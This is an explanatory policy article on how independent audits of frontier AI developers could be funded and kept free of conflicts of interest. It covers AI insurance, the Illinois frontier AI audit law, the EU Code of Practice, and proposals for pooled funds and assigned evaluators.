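AIUC tests an AI agent against its own standard, AIUC-1. The results determine whether the agent's maker can buy insurance and at what price (Insurance Journal, *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI*, 2025). AIUC's first policy for an AI agent went to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. The policy covers leaked data and financial losses from hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact) (TBPN, *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs*, 2026).

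The attraction is that an insurer loses money if it approves a dangerous product. Say that an agent has a 0.4% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss, and that testing and repairs would halve it. The insurer's expected saving is:

0.002 × $50 million = $100,000 a year

It could spend up to that amount on testing without losing money. It would be unhappy with a tester who missed the fault, unlike the clients in Gujarat, who were pleased with lenient auditors. Brundage and colleagues therefore call insurers "natural principals for auditing services". Two of the paper's many authors work at AIUC, including its co-founder Rajiv Dattani, so they have an interest in this recommendation.

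How well the incentives work depends on who bears the losses. Traditional insurers back AIUC. If they pay most of the claims while AIUC earns a fee on every policy, AIUC would gain by approving more agents, at least until the insurers noticed the cost. TBPN reports that AIUC modelled its standard partly on Moody's ratings, a slightly awkward precedent because bond issuers pay Moody's to rate their bonds.

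Insurance also does little to measure the largest risks. AIUC's policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Neely mentions the possibility that a $20 coding agent could cause $200 million of damage, four times that limit. The Illinois law counts property damage above $1 billion as catastrophic, which is 20 times the limit. An insurer that can lose no more than $50 million has no financial reason to pay for research into whether an accident would cost $50 million or $1 billion.

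Insurers would also face many claims at once if a widely used model failed. A fault that caused a full loss for each of 200 customers would cost $10 billion. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) expect this systemic risk to make it hard for insurers to reward good testing with lower premiums. They argue that governments also need to make developers clearly liable for the harm their systems cause. Even clear liability has limits, because nobody would be left to sue if AI wiped out humanity, as Levine (2025) points out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*.

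### What the Illinois law requires

Governments can also create customers by requiring audits. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier AI. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A startup that had hired staff for audits in New York would have lost the market it expected.

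The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later.

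Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Demand for audits will grow more slowly, because Illinois requires one a year for each developer rather than for each model. If ten companies built 200 such models, they would need ten audits a year between them.

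The auditor checks whether the lab has met the Act's rules on managing and disclosing catastrophic risk, including whether it has followed its own safety framework. This is different from judging whether its models are safe. For example, if a lab promised outside tests of every new model but tested only nine out of ten, the auditor would have to report a deviation. If another lab promised tests "as appropriate" and tested two out of ten, the auditor might find none.

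The lab chooses and pays the auditor. The Act forbids payment that depends on the results, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. Goodfire therefore could not audit its shareholder Anthropic, but this rule would not stop it from auditing Anthropic's rival OpenAI. The Act does not expressly limit how much of an auditor's revenue may come from one lab, ban the auditor from selling advice to the lab or require a cooling-off period. It calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", which might fill some of these gaps, but Brundage and colleagues say no universally accepted criteria exist yet for auditing frontier AI.

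Startups may not win most of the audit work. An auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so a large accounting firm could qualify by hiring a startup as a subcontractor. The startup would then depend for its sales on an accounting firm that depends on the lab.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the lab's published documents. The lab may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the signed report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, and it must explain its redactions as far as those concerns permit. The report must describe material failures to comply,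 and the lab may not redact them merely because they are embarrassing. The copies sent to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general may also contain redactions.

The Act protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not list the auditor among the recipients. An engineer who took the same concern to the auditor would have to rely on other protections. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers has given staff reason to be cautious.

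A lab that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report.

### The EU's Code of Practice

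The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers work closer to what Apollo and METR already do. According to Charnock and colleagues, companies that sign it must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" carry out model evaluations. Brundage and colleagues add that this work can include monitoring a model after it goes on sale.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it is presumed to have met the EU's AI Act. Many developers had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not. The evaluation requirement also depends on signatories being able to find qualified evaluators. This gives labs an excuse while the field is small, but the excuse becomes less convincing as more competent startups enter it.

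| | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Large frontier developers, by law | Developers that choose to sign |
| Outsider's main task | A yearly audit of compliance | Evaluations of models |
| Who finds the outsider | The lab | The lab |
| Possible exemption | Compliance with an equivalent federal audit rule, if Illinois recognises one | No qualified evaluator available |

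Congress could provide such a federal rule through the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce. Connecticut is trying an incentive instead. Its pilot programme lets companies verified by approved evaluators use that verification as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits.

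### More demand, same conflict

Compulsory audits will bring evaluators more money without making them much less dependent on the labs. If eight labs each paid $5 million for an Illinois audit, the market would be worth $40 million a year. An auditor with three of these clients and $5 million of other work would have revenue of $20 million. Each lab would provide 25% of it, well above the 10% or 15% limits that other professions use for a single client.

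The Act requires a lab to retain an auditor each year but doesn't stop it from switching auditors. On these invented figures, an auditor that reported a first violation would risk losing $5 million in fees for each year the lab might otherwise have stayed, while the lab would risk a $1 million penalty. The Gujarat audits showed that strict rules achieve little when companies can choose lenient inspectors. The reforms below all try to weaken the auditor's incentive to be lenient, but only some take the choice of auditor away from the lab.

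### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading labs each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. They put the top companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute $9.5 million to $50 million. The Frontier Model Forum could start the fund, and an independent nonprofit would run it. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, so they would no longer depend on a contract with any one lab. Koivula and Tlaie also want to rotate evaluators after a set period, because familiarity with a company can make them less critical.

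The main weakness of a voluntary fund is that a lab can stop paying after a harsh report. Kalkar and colleagues point to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million in a separate trust to fund the board for six years. The trust protects board members from day-to-day pressure, but the board still needs Meta to add money to it. Koivula and Tlaie also acknowledge that a fund shared by competitors could raise antitrust concerns, which is one reason they want a nonprofit to run it.

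Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory, with smaller firms paying less. Their precedents include the fees that drug companies pay for the US government's review of new medicines, and the fees that public companies pay to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors in the US. Compulsory payment would prevent labs from walking away, but a legislature would have to pass it, and the labs' allies could fight it there as they fought the audit rule in New York.

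Either kind of fund could leave an evaluator with one customer instead of a few large ones. An evaluator paid only by the fund would have less reason to please the labs but a strong reason to please the fund's managers. That is an improvement if the managers want accurate reports, but it makes their independence very important.

### Assigned evaluators and checks on their work

Kalkar and colleagues want a separate administrator to assign each job, because a fund that paid evaluators but let the labs pick them would leave much of the problem in place. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan of what they would test and what access they needed. A committee would reject bidders that lacked the necessary skill or security, then compare the remaining bids on cost. A lab could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not ask for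 one it preferred. The administrator would pay the evaluator after each completed stage, whatever the evaluator found.

The strongest objection is that there are too few good evaluators to assign. Brundage and colleagues estimate the staff of METR at 21 to 50 and of Apollo at 15 to 20. A rule that rotated assignments among all evaluators might send a weak team to examine the most dangerous model. Labs would also have to show their secrets to people they had not chosen, some of whom might soon work for a competitor. Kalkar and colleagues would require security checks and let evaluators form consortia, but they acknowledge that most of the institutions in their plan do not exist yet.

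Assigning evaluators does not ensure that they work carefully, so someone has to check their work. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body that approves evaluators inspect a random sample of their assignments, along with high-stakes cases and those that prompt credible complaints. The fund would keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the labs nor the original evaluator could veto its use. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw accreditation. These checks resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

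### Advice, cooling-off periods and disclosure

Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, following the rules for financial auditors after Enron. Brundage and colleagues also want a strict boundary between the two kinds of work. But the people who find a weakness are often the best people to fix it, as Apollo did with OpenAI's Codex auto-review, and a ban would also deprive small firms of income. The ban would do less harm if it applied client by client, so that an evaluator of OpenAI could still advise a bank or even another lab that it did not evaluate.

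Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods both for auditors who join a lab and for lab employees who become auditors, but worry that long periods would exclude too many of the field's few experts. They suggest that someone who has recently left a lab could work on a narrow technical part of an audit but not lead the audit. Former employees may also own shares that they cannot easily sell while a lab remains private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company under audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose any shares they hold in it.

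Disclosure is the cheapest reform and the easiest to start now. Brundage and colleagues propose public registers of evaluators' financial ties and favour standard contracts whose terms outsiders can read. AEF-1 already calls for evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, and the Illinois Act requires the audit report to list the conflicts of the people involved. The objection is that a reader who learns that a lab provides, say, 40% of an evaluator's revenue still doesn't know how far to discount the evaluator's report. Disclosure works best when a buyer or regulator can respond by choosing another evaluator.

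Illinois already has part of what a stronger system would need. From 2027, large frontier developers must pay the state a proportional share of the cost of administering the Act. The legislature could add the cost of the audits to that charge and let a public body choose the auditors. The agency that collects the money specialises in emergency management and homeland security, so it would probably need new staff who could judge whether AI auditors are competent.
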